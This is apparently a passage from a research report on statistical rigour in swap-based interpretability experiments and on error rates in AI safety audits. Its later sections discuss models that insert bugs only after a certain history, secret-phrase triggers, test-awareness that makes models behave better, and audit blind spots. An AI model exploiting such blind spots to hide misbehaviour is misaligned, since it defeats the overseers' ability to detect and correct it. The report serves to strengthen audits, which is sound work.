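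Comparing the best site's score with the distribution of best scores under the null model automatically accounts for how correlated the sites' scores are. If each site's scores are normally distributed under the null model, a site chosen in advance has to score 1.64 standard deviations above the mean to pass at the 5% level. The best of 36 independent sites has to reach 2.98, but if all 36 sites always had the same score, 1.64 would again be enough. Bonferroni's correction would set the threshold at about 3 in either case.

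The comparison needs another step if the score is clique size. In the earlier design with 1,000 inputs, a site that carried the answer had a clique of 500 with the real labels and with every shuffled set. If such a site is among the candidates, the highest score is at least 500 whether the labels are real or shuffled. The comparison then misses the site that carries the variable, which has a clique of 142 with the real labels and 115 with shuffled labels.

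The researcher can fix this by converting each score into a p-value at its own site before comparing sites. At each of the 36 sites, the researcher ranks the scores of all 1,000 versions (the real one and 999 shuffled ones) to get a p-value for each version, then keeps each version's smallest p-value across the sites. The real version passes if its smallest p-value is among the lowest 5% of those 1,000 values. The answer-carrying site no longer affects the result, because its p-value is 100% in every version.

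This method needs a table of swaps at every site, but the tables can be small. Covering 36 sites with 300 inputs takes about 3.2 million swaps, less than half the number that Geiger and colleagues ran at the one site they chose.

### Splitting inputs and not pairs

Another option is to search on one set of data and test on another. The researcher should divide the inputs before pairing them, because two sets of pairs drawn from the same inputs are not independent.

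In the worked case of 1,000 inputs, the success rate had a standard error of 0.64 percentage points, almost all of it from differences between inputs. If 36 sites all have a true success rate of 50% and their errors are independent, the best of them will score about 51.4% on average. If the researcher chose that site using half of the pairs, it would also score about 51.4% on the other half, because both halves contain the same inputs. An analyst who treated the pairs as independent would put this result more than 13 standard errors above 50%. On fresh inputs, the chosen site would average 50%.

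Splitting 1,000 inputs into a search half and a test half leaves 249,500 swaps within each half. The 500,000 swaps between the halves can't serve as independent evidence, because each involves an input used in the search. Excluding them loses about half of the possible swaps, but a researcher can save compute by not running them.

Similar inputs should also stay together when the data are split between choosing a site and testing it. When Geiger and colleagues trained BERT in 2020, they split the examples by word, so the negated training examples involved 27 narrower terms and the 200 test examples involved six others. For the swaps, however, they used the whole dataset both to choose the site and to find the cliques. Splitting by word again would have shown whether the chosen site also worked for unfamiliar words, although 88 of the 200 test examples are about dogs.

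A held-out set gives a reliable result only if the researcher doesn't keep changing the analysis after seeing it. It is therefore best to write down the site, the score, the null model, the number of swaps and any thresholds before running the test. Changing one threshold reversed the earlier comparison. A true hypothesis with 2% random failures had a larger near-clique than an answer-carrying site when the threshold was 95%, but a smaller one when it was 98%, so a researcher who tried both could pick the result they preferred.

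### Alignments trained to succeed

The possible directions within a site can't be counted, unlike sites and thresholds. Distributed alignment search (DAS), for example, adjusts 3,071 numbers to fit a single direction among 3,072 units. A later variant that Li and colleagues describe also learns how many directions to swap.

The training can overfit to its inputs, which held-out inputs or a control fitted to shuffled labels can detect. But a swap along a learned direction can also succeed on new inputs through a pathway that the network doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) called this an interpretability illusion in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*

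Their simplest example is a network that copies a number *x* to its output through three hidden units:

- the first unit holds *x*, but the output ignores it;
- the second is always 0, but the output would count it twice;
- the third holds *x*, and the output uses it.

With 1 as the base and 5 as the source, the base's hidden units are (1, 0, 1). Swapping the third unit gives (1, 0, 5), so the output is 5, as expected. Swapping along the direction that weights the first two units equally also works, because it adds 2 to each of them, giving (3, 2, 1) and an output of 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This swap takes information about the source from the first unit and changes the output through the second unit, although neither normally carries *x* to the output.

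Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small, using a task in which the model must work out who receives an object. If Mary and John go to a shop and John hands over some milk, the model should name Mary. The variable was which name came first. Earlier work had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 send this information to heads in layers 9 to 11. The MLP in layer 8, a block of 3,072 units between them, seemed to contribute almost nothing.

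DAS nevertheless found a direction in that MLP that moved the model towards the wrong name, as the hypothesis predicted. The table compares it with a direction in the residual stream, the running total of all the layers' outputs. The effect is the average percentage by which the swap reduced the model's preference for the correct name. An effect above 100% means the preference reversed on average.

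| What was swapped | Effect in the MLP | Answers changed | Effect in the residual stream | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| learned direction | 46.7% | 4.2% | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| the same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| the whole site | −8% | 0.0% | 123.6% | 54.8% |

The disconnected part of the MLP direction is the part that later computation can't read. The MLP compresses its 3,072 units into 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions have no effect on the output. Removing that part should make no difference to a genuine representation, according to Makelov and colleagues, but here it removed most of the effect. (In the residual stream, no direction is invisible to all later layers, so they removed the part that three important attention heads don't read.)

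These results came from held-out sentences with different names, objects, places and templates, so overfitting doesn't explain them. Makelov and colleagues even found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones.

### The dispute over the illusion

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) rejected the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argued that activations normally vary in directions that later layers ignore, so a genuine representation will often have a disconnected part. In the copying network, they took the third unit, which Makelov and colleagues accept as genuinely representing *x*, and removed its disconnected part. Swapping from *x* = 5 into *x* = 1 along the remaining direction then gave an output of 1.8 instead of 5, which is 20% of the original effect. The test would therefore reject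 a direction that both sides consider genuine.

The 20% depends on the direction's length. Removing the disconnected part shortens the direction, and Wu and colleagues did not rescale it. If we rescale it to length 1, as in Makelov and colleagues' definition of a swap, the output is exactly 5. Wu and colleagues expected rescaling to make the result worse, but given the network's weights, it restores the whole effect. The supposedly illusory direction also gives 5 after the same treatment, and without rescaling it keeps 40% of its effect, more than the genuine one. The test fails to identify the genuine direction in this network with or without rescaling, so Wu and colleagues' broader objection stands.

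Wu and colleagues also pointed out that the MLP swaps changed at most 4.2% of answers, which they took as a failure to find anything. Their own work on Alpaca had reached success rates of about 85%, even on inputs unlike those used in training. Makelov and colleagues had defended their measure by arguing that several components often contribute to the same task. Three components that each move the preference halfway would change the answer together, even though each may never change it alone.

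Judged by success rate, Wu and colleagues are right about this example, since no researcher would accept a hypothesis that succeeds 4.2% of the time. But their objection doesn't apply to a second experiment, in which Makelov and colleagues made the larger GPT-2 XL name the wrong object for a fact, such as placing the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The learned directions changed the model's answers in that experiment, and removing their disconnected parts eliminated the effect.

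Comparing the direction with the whole site seems more convincing than removing part of the direction. If GPT-2's MLP normally passed on the order of the names, swapping its whole activation should have pushed the model towards the wrong name, but it pushed the model slightly the other way. In the residual stream, swapping the whole site and swapping only the learned direction had similar effects. This check requires only one more set of swaps and no theory about which part of a direction is real.

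### When several explanations fit equally well

More data can't settle which direction the copying network "really" uses. Write a direction of length 1 as (*v*₁, *v*₂, *v*₃). A swap along it succeeds for every pair of inputs whenever

(*v*₁ + *v*₃)(2*v*₂ + *v*₃) = 1

Infinitely many directions satisfy this equation, which follows from the weights and isn't in either paper. They include the third unit alone, the first two units in equal parts, the first and third in equal parts, and the second and third in a ratio of two to one. All of them have a 100% success rate, so neither correcting for multiple testing nor using a held-out set can distinguish them.

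Statisticians would say the direction is not identifiable from the swaps. Both sides of the dispute accept a version of this. Makelov and colleagues note that rotating the hidden layer turns the illusory direction into the genuine one, and they call the distinction artificial in this small network. But they argue that a similar rotation in a real model would have to mix different components, such as an MLP and the residual stream. Wu and colleagues see the same small network as copying its input in more than one way.

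*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* proved in 2025 that, under certain assumptions, entire algorithms can also be unidentifiable when alignments are unrestricted. If every input produces different activations at a site, a sufficiently flexible alignment can work like a lookup table, identifying the input from its activations and assigning whatever value the hypothesis requires. It can also select replacement activations that lead to the required output. This helps explain how flexible alignments could reach a perfect score even in untrained language models.

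Even without such flexibility, two hypotheses can predict the same output for every swap in the experiment, as happened with the BERT site that held the identities of two words but not their relation. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers should use causal inference to work out what makes a translation from activations to high-level structures valid, and what data or assumptions it requires.

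For swaps, the researcher therefore has to restrict the allowed alignments in advance or find other evidence. Makelov and colleagues found other evidence for their direction in the residual stream. They separately calculated which direction would most strongly shift the later heads' attention from one name to the other. Its cosine similarity to the learned direction was 0.78, compared with 1 for identical directions and typically about 0.03 for two random ones. They also found that the earlier heads known to send the information write to the learned direction.

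### Checking results as they arrive

Stopping an experiment when the success rate looks good is another way of choosing the best of several results. An ordinary 95% interval is valid for one look at a sample size fixed in advance. With ten equally spaced looks, the chance that it excludes the true value at least once is about 19%, and with unlimited looks it approaches 100%.

Certified Interventional Fidelity, which Asiaee presented at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence in 2026, uses intervals that remain valid however often the results are checked as swaps accumulate. The simplest version divides the permitted 5% chance of error among all possible sample sizes, giving each size *n* a share proportional to 1/*n*². The shares add up to 5%, so the chance that any of the intervals misses the true value is at most 5%. This makes the intervals wider. After 1,000 swaps, the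 margin is 9.5 percentage points, compared with 4.3 for the corresponding interval that allows only one check.

A second version is narrower and works like a series of bets. For each possible success rate *m*, an imaginary gambler starts with a capital of 1 and bets on each swap. The result is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and each swap multiplies the capital by

1 + λ(result − *m*)

The bet size λ can depend only on earlier results. If *m* is the true rate, the bets are fair, and the chance that the capital ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The interval contains every rate for which the capital has stayed below 20.

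If every swap succeeds and the gambler always bets 0.5, the largest bet in Asiaee's version, then each success multiplies the capital by 1.05 when testing against a success rate of 90%, and the capital passes 20 after 62 swaps. In Asiaee's digit-recognition experiment, it took 64 swaps to show that a perfect match had a success rate of at least 90%. That is two more than in the example above, probably because the bets start at zero and have to grow. The simplest version needed 889 swaps.

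Asiaee tested the intervals in 500 runs of each set-up. In one set-up, the experimenter checked the interval after every ten samples and stopped as soon as it excluded a chosen value. The betting intervals contained the true rate in 93% to 100% of runs, always at or above their nominal coverage.

Choosing the best of several sites still needs a correction. Asiaee suggests dividing the permitted error among the candidates, or at least stating that the selection makes the intervals too optimistic. In a betting test, correcting for 36 sites raises the required capital from 20 to 720, but this only raises the number of successes needed in a row from 62 to 135.

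*Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation* (Khera, 2026) uses a related method to test many features by removing them and measuring the effect. The method limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false candidates among those that pass. With 36 candidates and a limit of 5%, a candidate needs a capital of 720 to pass alone, but two can pass together with 360 each. The guarantee holds however the candidates are related, so the method suits sites in neighbouring layers.

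### What the intervals assume about the pairs

These intervals are too narrow if the pairs come from a small pool of inputs. The simplest solution is to use each input in only one pair, so a run of 64 swaps would need just 128 inputs.

Asiaee also allows researchers to concentrate on swaps that seem likely to fail. For example, they could draw 70% of the swaps from the ordinary distribution and 30% from a targeted one that changes as results arrive. To correct for the targeting, researchers weight each result by the swap's probability under the ordinary distribution divided by its actual probability of selection. In this example, no weight can exceed 1/0.7, or about 1.43. The base inputs must still be drawn at random, but the rest of the swap, including the source input, can be targeted.

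In Asiaee's comparison, targeting swaps based on earlier failures didn't reduce the number needed. To show that a poor match had a success rate below 70%, random sampling took a median of 88 swaps and targeting took 118. To show that a good match had a rate above 90%, random sampling took a median of 1,217 and targeting took 3,800. There were only five runs of each kind and the results varied widely, but they give little reason to use targeting to estimate a success rate.

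### Predicting the result on new networks

The strictest way to prevent a search from influencing a test is to make the prediction before the test data exist. Bugaud (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks*, builds a procedure on this idea. It has three stages:

1. **Predict:** derive a prediction from the proposed mechanism, register it, and then test it on networks that played no part in forming it.
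2. **Intervene:** change the mechanism inside the networks, with controls for other explanations, and check whether larger changes have larger effects.
3. **Validate:** test whether the claim still holds under different conditions, without readjusting any settings.

Bugaud applied this to small recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time, and to a mechanism involving dimensions that stay the same whatever the input. Bugaud tested the prediction on 300 new networks. At the threshold registered in advance, 97.8% of the networks it flagged were flagged correctly, and it found 92.0% of those it should have flagged. Altering the proposed mechanism caused the expected failure in all 393 cases, and the claim held in all 160 tests at 12.5 times the original scale.

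Of 15 candidate hypotheses, 13 failed to meet their registered thresholds. A researcher who tested 15 false hypotheses at the 5% level and reported only the best would have a 54% chance of reporting a false pass, assuming independent tests. Reporting all 15 lets readers see how many hypotheses were tested to find the two that passed.

A claim about one large language model can't be tested on 300 newly trained copies, although training 300 small networks is easy. A researcher could still register the site, the alignment and the lowest acceptable success rate before collecting new inputs with unfamiliar words and sentence patterns. For a smaller model such as BERT, it would also be practical to retrain from several random starting points and predict which site will carry the variable in each new network.

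## False-confidence rates in a safety audit

The developer of an AI model, or an outside organisation, may run a safety audit to examine whether the model is safe enough to use. Suppose an audit includes the claim that a model computes a particular variable when it decides whether to refuse a request, based on a swap experiment that was significant at the 5% level. The 5% is the test's false-positive rate, the chance that a false hypothesis passes. The auditor wants the false-confidence rate, the share of passed hypotheses that are false, which can be far higher.

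### From the false-positive rate to the false-confidence rate

Let *T* be the share of tested hypotheses that are true (the base rate), *F* the false-positive rate and *W* the power. True hypotheses that pass make up *T* × *W* of everything tested, and false ones that pass make up (1 − *T*) × *F*. The false-confidence rate is the second group's share of all passes:

(1 − *T*)*F* / [(1 − *T*)*F* + *TW*]

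If an audit tests 1,000 hypotheses, of which 100 are true, and its test has 80% power, 80 of the true hypotheses pass. At a 5% false-positive rate, 45 of the 900 false hypotheses also pass, so the false-confidence rate, the share of passes that are false, is 45 out of 125, or 36%. If the null model is wrong for these hypotheses and the real false-positive rate is 50%, 450 false hypotheses pass and the false-confidence rate is 85%.

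The base rate matters just as much. This table keeps the power at 80%:

| Share of hypotheses that are true | False-positive rate 0.5% | 5% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.6% | 6% | 38% |
| 10% | 5% | 36% | 85% |
| 1% | 38% | 86% | 98% |

Nobody knows the base rate of true hypotheses about neural networks. It is probably higher for a few ideas that a researcher has developed over months than for thousands of candidates from an automated search. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* makes the related point that when the data fit several explanations equally well, the chance of finding a spurious one grows with the size and complexity of the hypothesis space.

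An auditor can estimate a rough upper limit on the false-confidence rate without knowing the base rate. On average, false passes make up at most a share *F* of all hypotheses tested, so the false-confidence rate is at most about *F* divided by the share that passed. In the first example, 12.5% passed, so the limit is 5 / 12.5, or 40%, close to the true 36%. The auditor needs the real false-positive rate and a count of every hypothesis tested, including those that failed. With only a handful of hypotheses, the share that passed is too uncertain for the limit to be very useful.

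The 36% is an average over all passes. A hypothesis with a p-value of 0.1% usually deserves more trust than one with a p-value of 4%, but only if the null model describes the ways the hypothesis might be false. For example, an answer-carrying site on MoNLI would have an extremely low p-value against random edges, even though the hypothesis is false.

### How the real rate can reach 50%

The real false-positive rate is an average over the kinds of false hypothesis that researchers test. Suppose that false hypotheses about inert or answer-carrying sites always pass, and that all other false hypotheses pass 5% of the time, as intended. The overall rate reaches 50% if 47% of the false hypotheses are about inert or answer-carrying sites. Even if only 10% are, the overall rate is 14.5%, and the false-confidence rate in the example rises from 36% to 62%.

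These combinations of summary and null model allow it to happen:

| Summary | Null model | False hypotheses that can pass |
|---|---|---|
| success rate, all swaps | coin-flip outputs | inert sites, if one value of the variable is more common |
| success rate, impactful swaps | coin-flip outputs | answer-carrying sites, if one context is more common |
| largest clique or near-clique | independent or rewired edges | answer-carrying sites, and inert ones unless the set must contain successful impactful swaps |
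| largest clique | labels shuffled one input at a time | sites where swaps work only between near-duplicates |
| success rate | labels shuffled one input at a time | sites that carry a related variable |
| effect of a trained direction | random directions | directions that change the output for some other reason |

Searching over many sites raises the rate further, unless the null model repeats the search.

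A mismatched null model can also leave a test with little power. A true hypothesis whose swaps sometimes fail at random passes only about 5% of the time when tested against random edges at a matched density. Suppose 100 of 1,000 hypotheses are true, all of this kind, and half of the 900 false ones pass. Then 5 true and 450 false hypotheses pass, so passing lowers a hypothesis's probability of being true from 10% to about 1%.

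### Inputs outside the clique and outside the sample

A hypothesis can be true for only some inputs, but an audit has to cover the inputs that the model will receive in use. The best clique for BERT on MQNLI contained 38.3% of the sampled inputs. This result gives no information about the other 61.7%, and it doesn't help determine which group a new input belongs to.

Even 38.3% overstates the coverage, because the sample excluded inputs that BERT got wrong, which may be the most important ones for a safety audit. BERT scored 88% on the task, so the clique represents about 34% of all inputs.

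Suppose instead that none of the 1,000 inputs had failed. Here, an input fails if its swaps go wrong with most partners, so a full table would be sure to expose it. If a share *q* of all inputs fail, the chance that 1,000 independent draws include none of them is (1 − *q*)¹⁰⁰⁰. This equals 5% when *q* is 0.3%, so 0.3% is the 95% upper bound on the share of failing inputs. For other sample sizes, the bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of inputs tested. A model that answers a million requests a day could therefore receive up to 3,000 failing inputs daily without contradicting the experiment.

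The 499,500 pairs do not tighten this bound. Treating them as independent would give 3 / 499,500, or 0.0006%, which is about 500 times too low. A type of input with a frequency of 0.3% has a 5% chance of being missing from the sample, in which case it is missing from every pair.

A researcher can therefore improve coverage by testing more inputs with fewer partners each. Swapping 30,000 new inputs in both directions with ten partners from a well-tested pool takes 600,000 swaps, fewer than the 999,000 in a full table of 1,000 inputs. If no failing input is found, the bound falls from 0.3% to 0.01%. Ten partners are enough for this purpose because an input that fails with half of its partners would pass with all ten only about one time in a thousand.

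The bound doesn't apply to the members of a clique, because the search has already removed the inputs that failed. It also assumes that future inputs come from the same distribution as the sample, but an attacker need not choose inputs from that distribution. If a model misbehaves only when its input contains a secret phrase, that phrase may never occur in ordinary text, in which case no number of ordinary inputs will reveal the misbehavior.

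Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a risk assessment of the company's model Claude Mythos Preview, describes a test of Anthropic's auditing methods. Anthropic trained a model to put bugs into code, but only after it had worked across several separate contexts with the same external memory file. The audit did not detect this behaviour. Anthropic considers this consistent with its view that an audit may miss behaviour that rarely or never occurs on the audited inputs, and adds that its monitoring does detect this model's harmful behaviour. Testing more inputs of the usual kind would not have helped the audit if none of them recreated the necessary history.

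Even a large audit can also miss cases if some inputs are left out by accident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which its models had broken into real computer systems during tests that were supposed to be simulations. A scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents. The automated search that assembled those transcripts had missed another set in which the model also had internet access, and that set contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that a first stage had flagged, and found no further cases as serious.

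The Alignment Research Center hopes to estimate the probability of catastrophic behaviour from the structure a model learned in training, even if nobody has ever observed such behaviour (Winer, 2026, *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*). This is still a goal. The estimate would require a description of the relevant inputs, so it would presumably not cover an attacker whose inputs the description left out.

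### Claiming that a mechanism is absent

Audits make two kinds of claim about mechanisms. One is that a mechanism is present, for example that a model uses a certain variable when it refuses a request. The other is that a dangerous mechanism is absent, for example that the model has no mechanism for recognising tests and behaving better during them. The false-confidence rate applies to the first kind. For the second, the auditor needs to know how often the mechanism exists even though the test didn't find it:

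*T*(1 − *W*) / [*T*(1 − *W*) + (1 − *T*)(1 − *F*)]

Here *T* is the chance, before the test, that the dangerous mechanism exists. If it is 10% and the false-positive rate is 5%, the result depends on the power as follows:

| Power | Chance that the mechanism exists after a negative test |
|---|---|
| 95% | 0.6% |
| 80% | 2.3% |
| 50% | 5.5% |
| 20% | 8.6% |
| 5% | 10% |

In the last row, the test provides no evidence because it flags models with and without the mechanism equally often. Reporting only the final probability can hide this. If a model had a 1% chance of containing the mechanism before the test, the chance will still be about 1% after a negative result from a useless test, so the audit should also report the earlier probability.

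A swap experiment is poorly suited to showing that a mechanism is absent, because it tests one hypothesis at one site under one alignment, and a failure there doesn't rule out other sites or alignments. Geiger and colleagues listed several reasons why the MoNLI algorithm might fit more of BERT than their cliques covered, and each would also apply to a dangerous mechanism that a search failed to find. Combining several tests helps less if they share a weakness. Two tests that each miss half of the dangerous mechanisms will together miss a quarter if their misses are independent, but half if they miss the same ones.

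Researchers can measure a test's power by planting mechanisms and counting how many the test finds. For swaps, they could use the training method that Geiger and colleagues developed in 2021, which makes swaps succeed at a chosen site. They would train some networks with the mechanism and others without it, then give all of them to an analyst who doesn't know which is which. The analyst should run the whole procedure, including the search for a site. The share of networks in which the analyst reports the mechanism is the test's power in the first group and its real false-positive rate in the second. The second group should ideally include networks with inert and answer-carrying sites, since these produce false positives when the null model is mismatched.

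Measuring a test's power and false-positive rate takes many networks in which the mechanism is known to be present or absent. If a test finds all *k* planted mechanisms, the 95% lower confidence bound on its power is 0.05^(1/*k*). The bound is only 37% after three successes out of three, and it takes 14 successes without a miss to reach 80% and 59 to reach 95%. Similarly, 59 networks without the mechanism and no false alarms would show, with the same confidence, that the false-positive rate is at most 5%. Training this many networks is feasible if they are small. For a large language model, researchers would have to fine-tune copies of one trained model, and mechanisms added this way may be easier or harder to find than those that arise in ordinary training.

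Anthropic gives counts of this kind for its audits as a whole. An automated auditing method found 7 of 10 unusual behaviours that researchers had given models through instructions. In another exercise, a person working with an automated auditor identified all three models that researchers had trained to undermine the company and flagged neither of two harmless ones. By the same kind of calculation, the first result gives a lower bound of 39% on the power, and flagging neither harmless model is compatible with a false-positive rate as high as 78%.

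Pooling these counts into a single figure would be a mistake because the exercises used different models and methods, and only one had a planted trait that researchers had extensively optimised to be hard to discover. The bounds also hold only for mechanisms like the planted ones. An audit can do well on several kinds of misbehaviour and still miss another, as with the model that used a memory file.

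### What published audits report

No audit or system card (a developer's description of a model and its safety tests) from 2025 or 2026 seems to base a safety claim on a graph of pairwise swaps. One likely reason is that a swap experiment requires a hypothesis precise enough to predict the output for every pair of inputs, and nobody has one for whether a model will sabotage research.

Audits do use other interventions on activations, most prominently steering, in which researchers strengthen or suppress a direction in the activations while the model runs. Models sometimes recognise that they are being tested, and might behave better as a result. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* (2025) includes experiments that suppress the internal representations associated with this awareness and measure the effect, both in scenarios that tempt the model to misbehave and in longer audit conversations.

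Anthropic repeated the approach with Mythos Preview in 2026. Suppressing the representations modestly increased some kinds of misbehaviour, such as cooperating with harmful instructions, but had limited effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation. Anthropic treats this as some evidence that the model isn't hiding misaligned behaviour that would appear only when it believes a situation is real. The strength of that evidence depends on how often steering would expose such behaviour if it existed, and Anthropic acknowledges that it has no direct evidence that steering would do so reliably. It also did not use steering in its most realistic audit set-ups, and its discussion of steering in the risk update gives no false-positive rate or statistical power.

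A small effect on deception could therefore mean there was no hidden deception, or the steering left the model's awareness of the test intact. The increases in other misbehaviour are ambiguous too, because disturbing a model's activations might make it less careful for reasons unrelated to testing. Steering along a direction fitted to scrambled labels would help separate these explanations. In Eftekharizadeh's experiment, that kind of control reproduced most of an effect that had seemed specific.

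Anthropic's main safeguard against this problem is evidence from monitored use inside the company, where the situations are real. This evidence is weakest for extreme or adversarial situations, so Anthropic has to rely more on steering there.

Audits also use interpretability to claim that something is present. In the system card for Mythos 5, Anthropic states that its interpretability analyses indicate the model is aware, while taking some reckless actions, that they are transgressive. This is weak evidence about the reckless actions if the same analyses often give that result for ordinary ones, so readers need to know how often they do to judge the claim.

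The central claim of absence in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is that severe and pervasive misalignment unknown to the company is very unlikely. Misalignment here means, roughly, that a model acts against the values its developer intended. The report supports the claim with evidence that includes experience with earlier models, an examination of the training process and the results of the alignment assessment. One limitation it lists is that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

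Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed this argument for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of the company's safeguards and alignment training. They judged the report nowhere near sufficient to rule out misalignment with confidence, and doubted that the methods would have revealed a higher risk if there had been one.

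In this report's terms, that last doubt is about power. The reviewers accepted the conclusion largely for reasons that don't depend on the tests for misalignment, so their agreement isn't evidence that those tests work. Their argument relies on the models' limited capabilities, so it will weaken as models improve.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but the reviewers say that it removed nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions during its review.

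Other developers may rely less on model internals. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) names three approaches: fixed sets of tests, monitoring during training and deployment, and adversarial auditing. None of these requires an intervention on activations, but all three raise the same questions about power and coverage. For example, a fixed set of tests can also miss a behaviour that its inputs don't trigger.

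### What an audit report should state

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that AI companies do not make structured, standardised claims about risk that others could cleanly verify or refute. For evidence from swaps, a checkable report would include:

1. **The claim:** whether a mechanism is present or absent, at which site and under which alignment.
2. **The inputs:** where they came from, how many were independent, and how many the researchers dropped because the model got them wrong.
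3. **The results:** success rates for each type of pair, with margins of error that allow for shared inputs, and the size and content of any clique.
4. **The null model:** what it randomises, and which false explanations would still pass.
5. **The search:** every hypothesis, site and threshold that the researchers tried, including the failures.
6. **The error rates:** how many planted mechanisms the full procedure found, and how many networks without the mechanism it wrongly flagged.
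7. **The probability that the claim is wrong:** calculated for a range of base rates, since nobody knows the right one.
8. **The coverage:** an upper bound on the frequency of failing inputs, and the kinds of input to which the bound doesn't apply.
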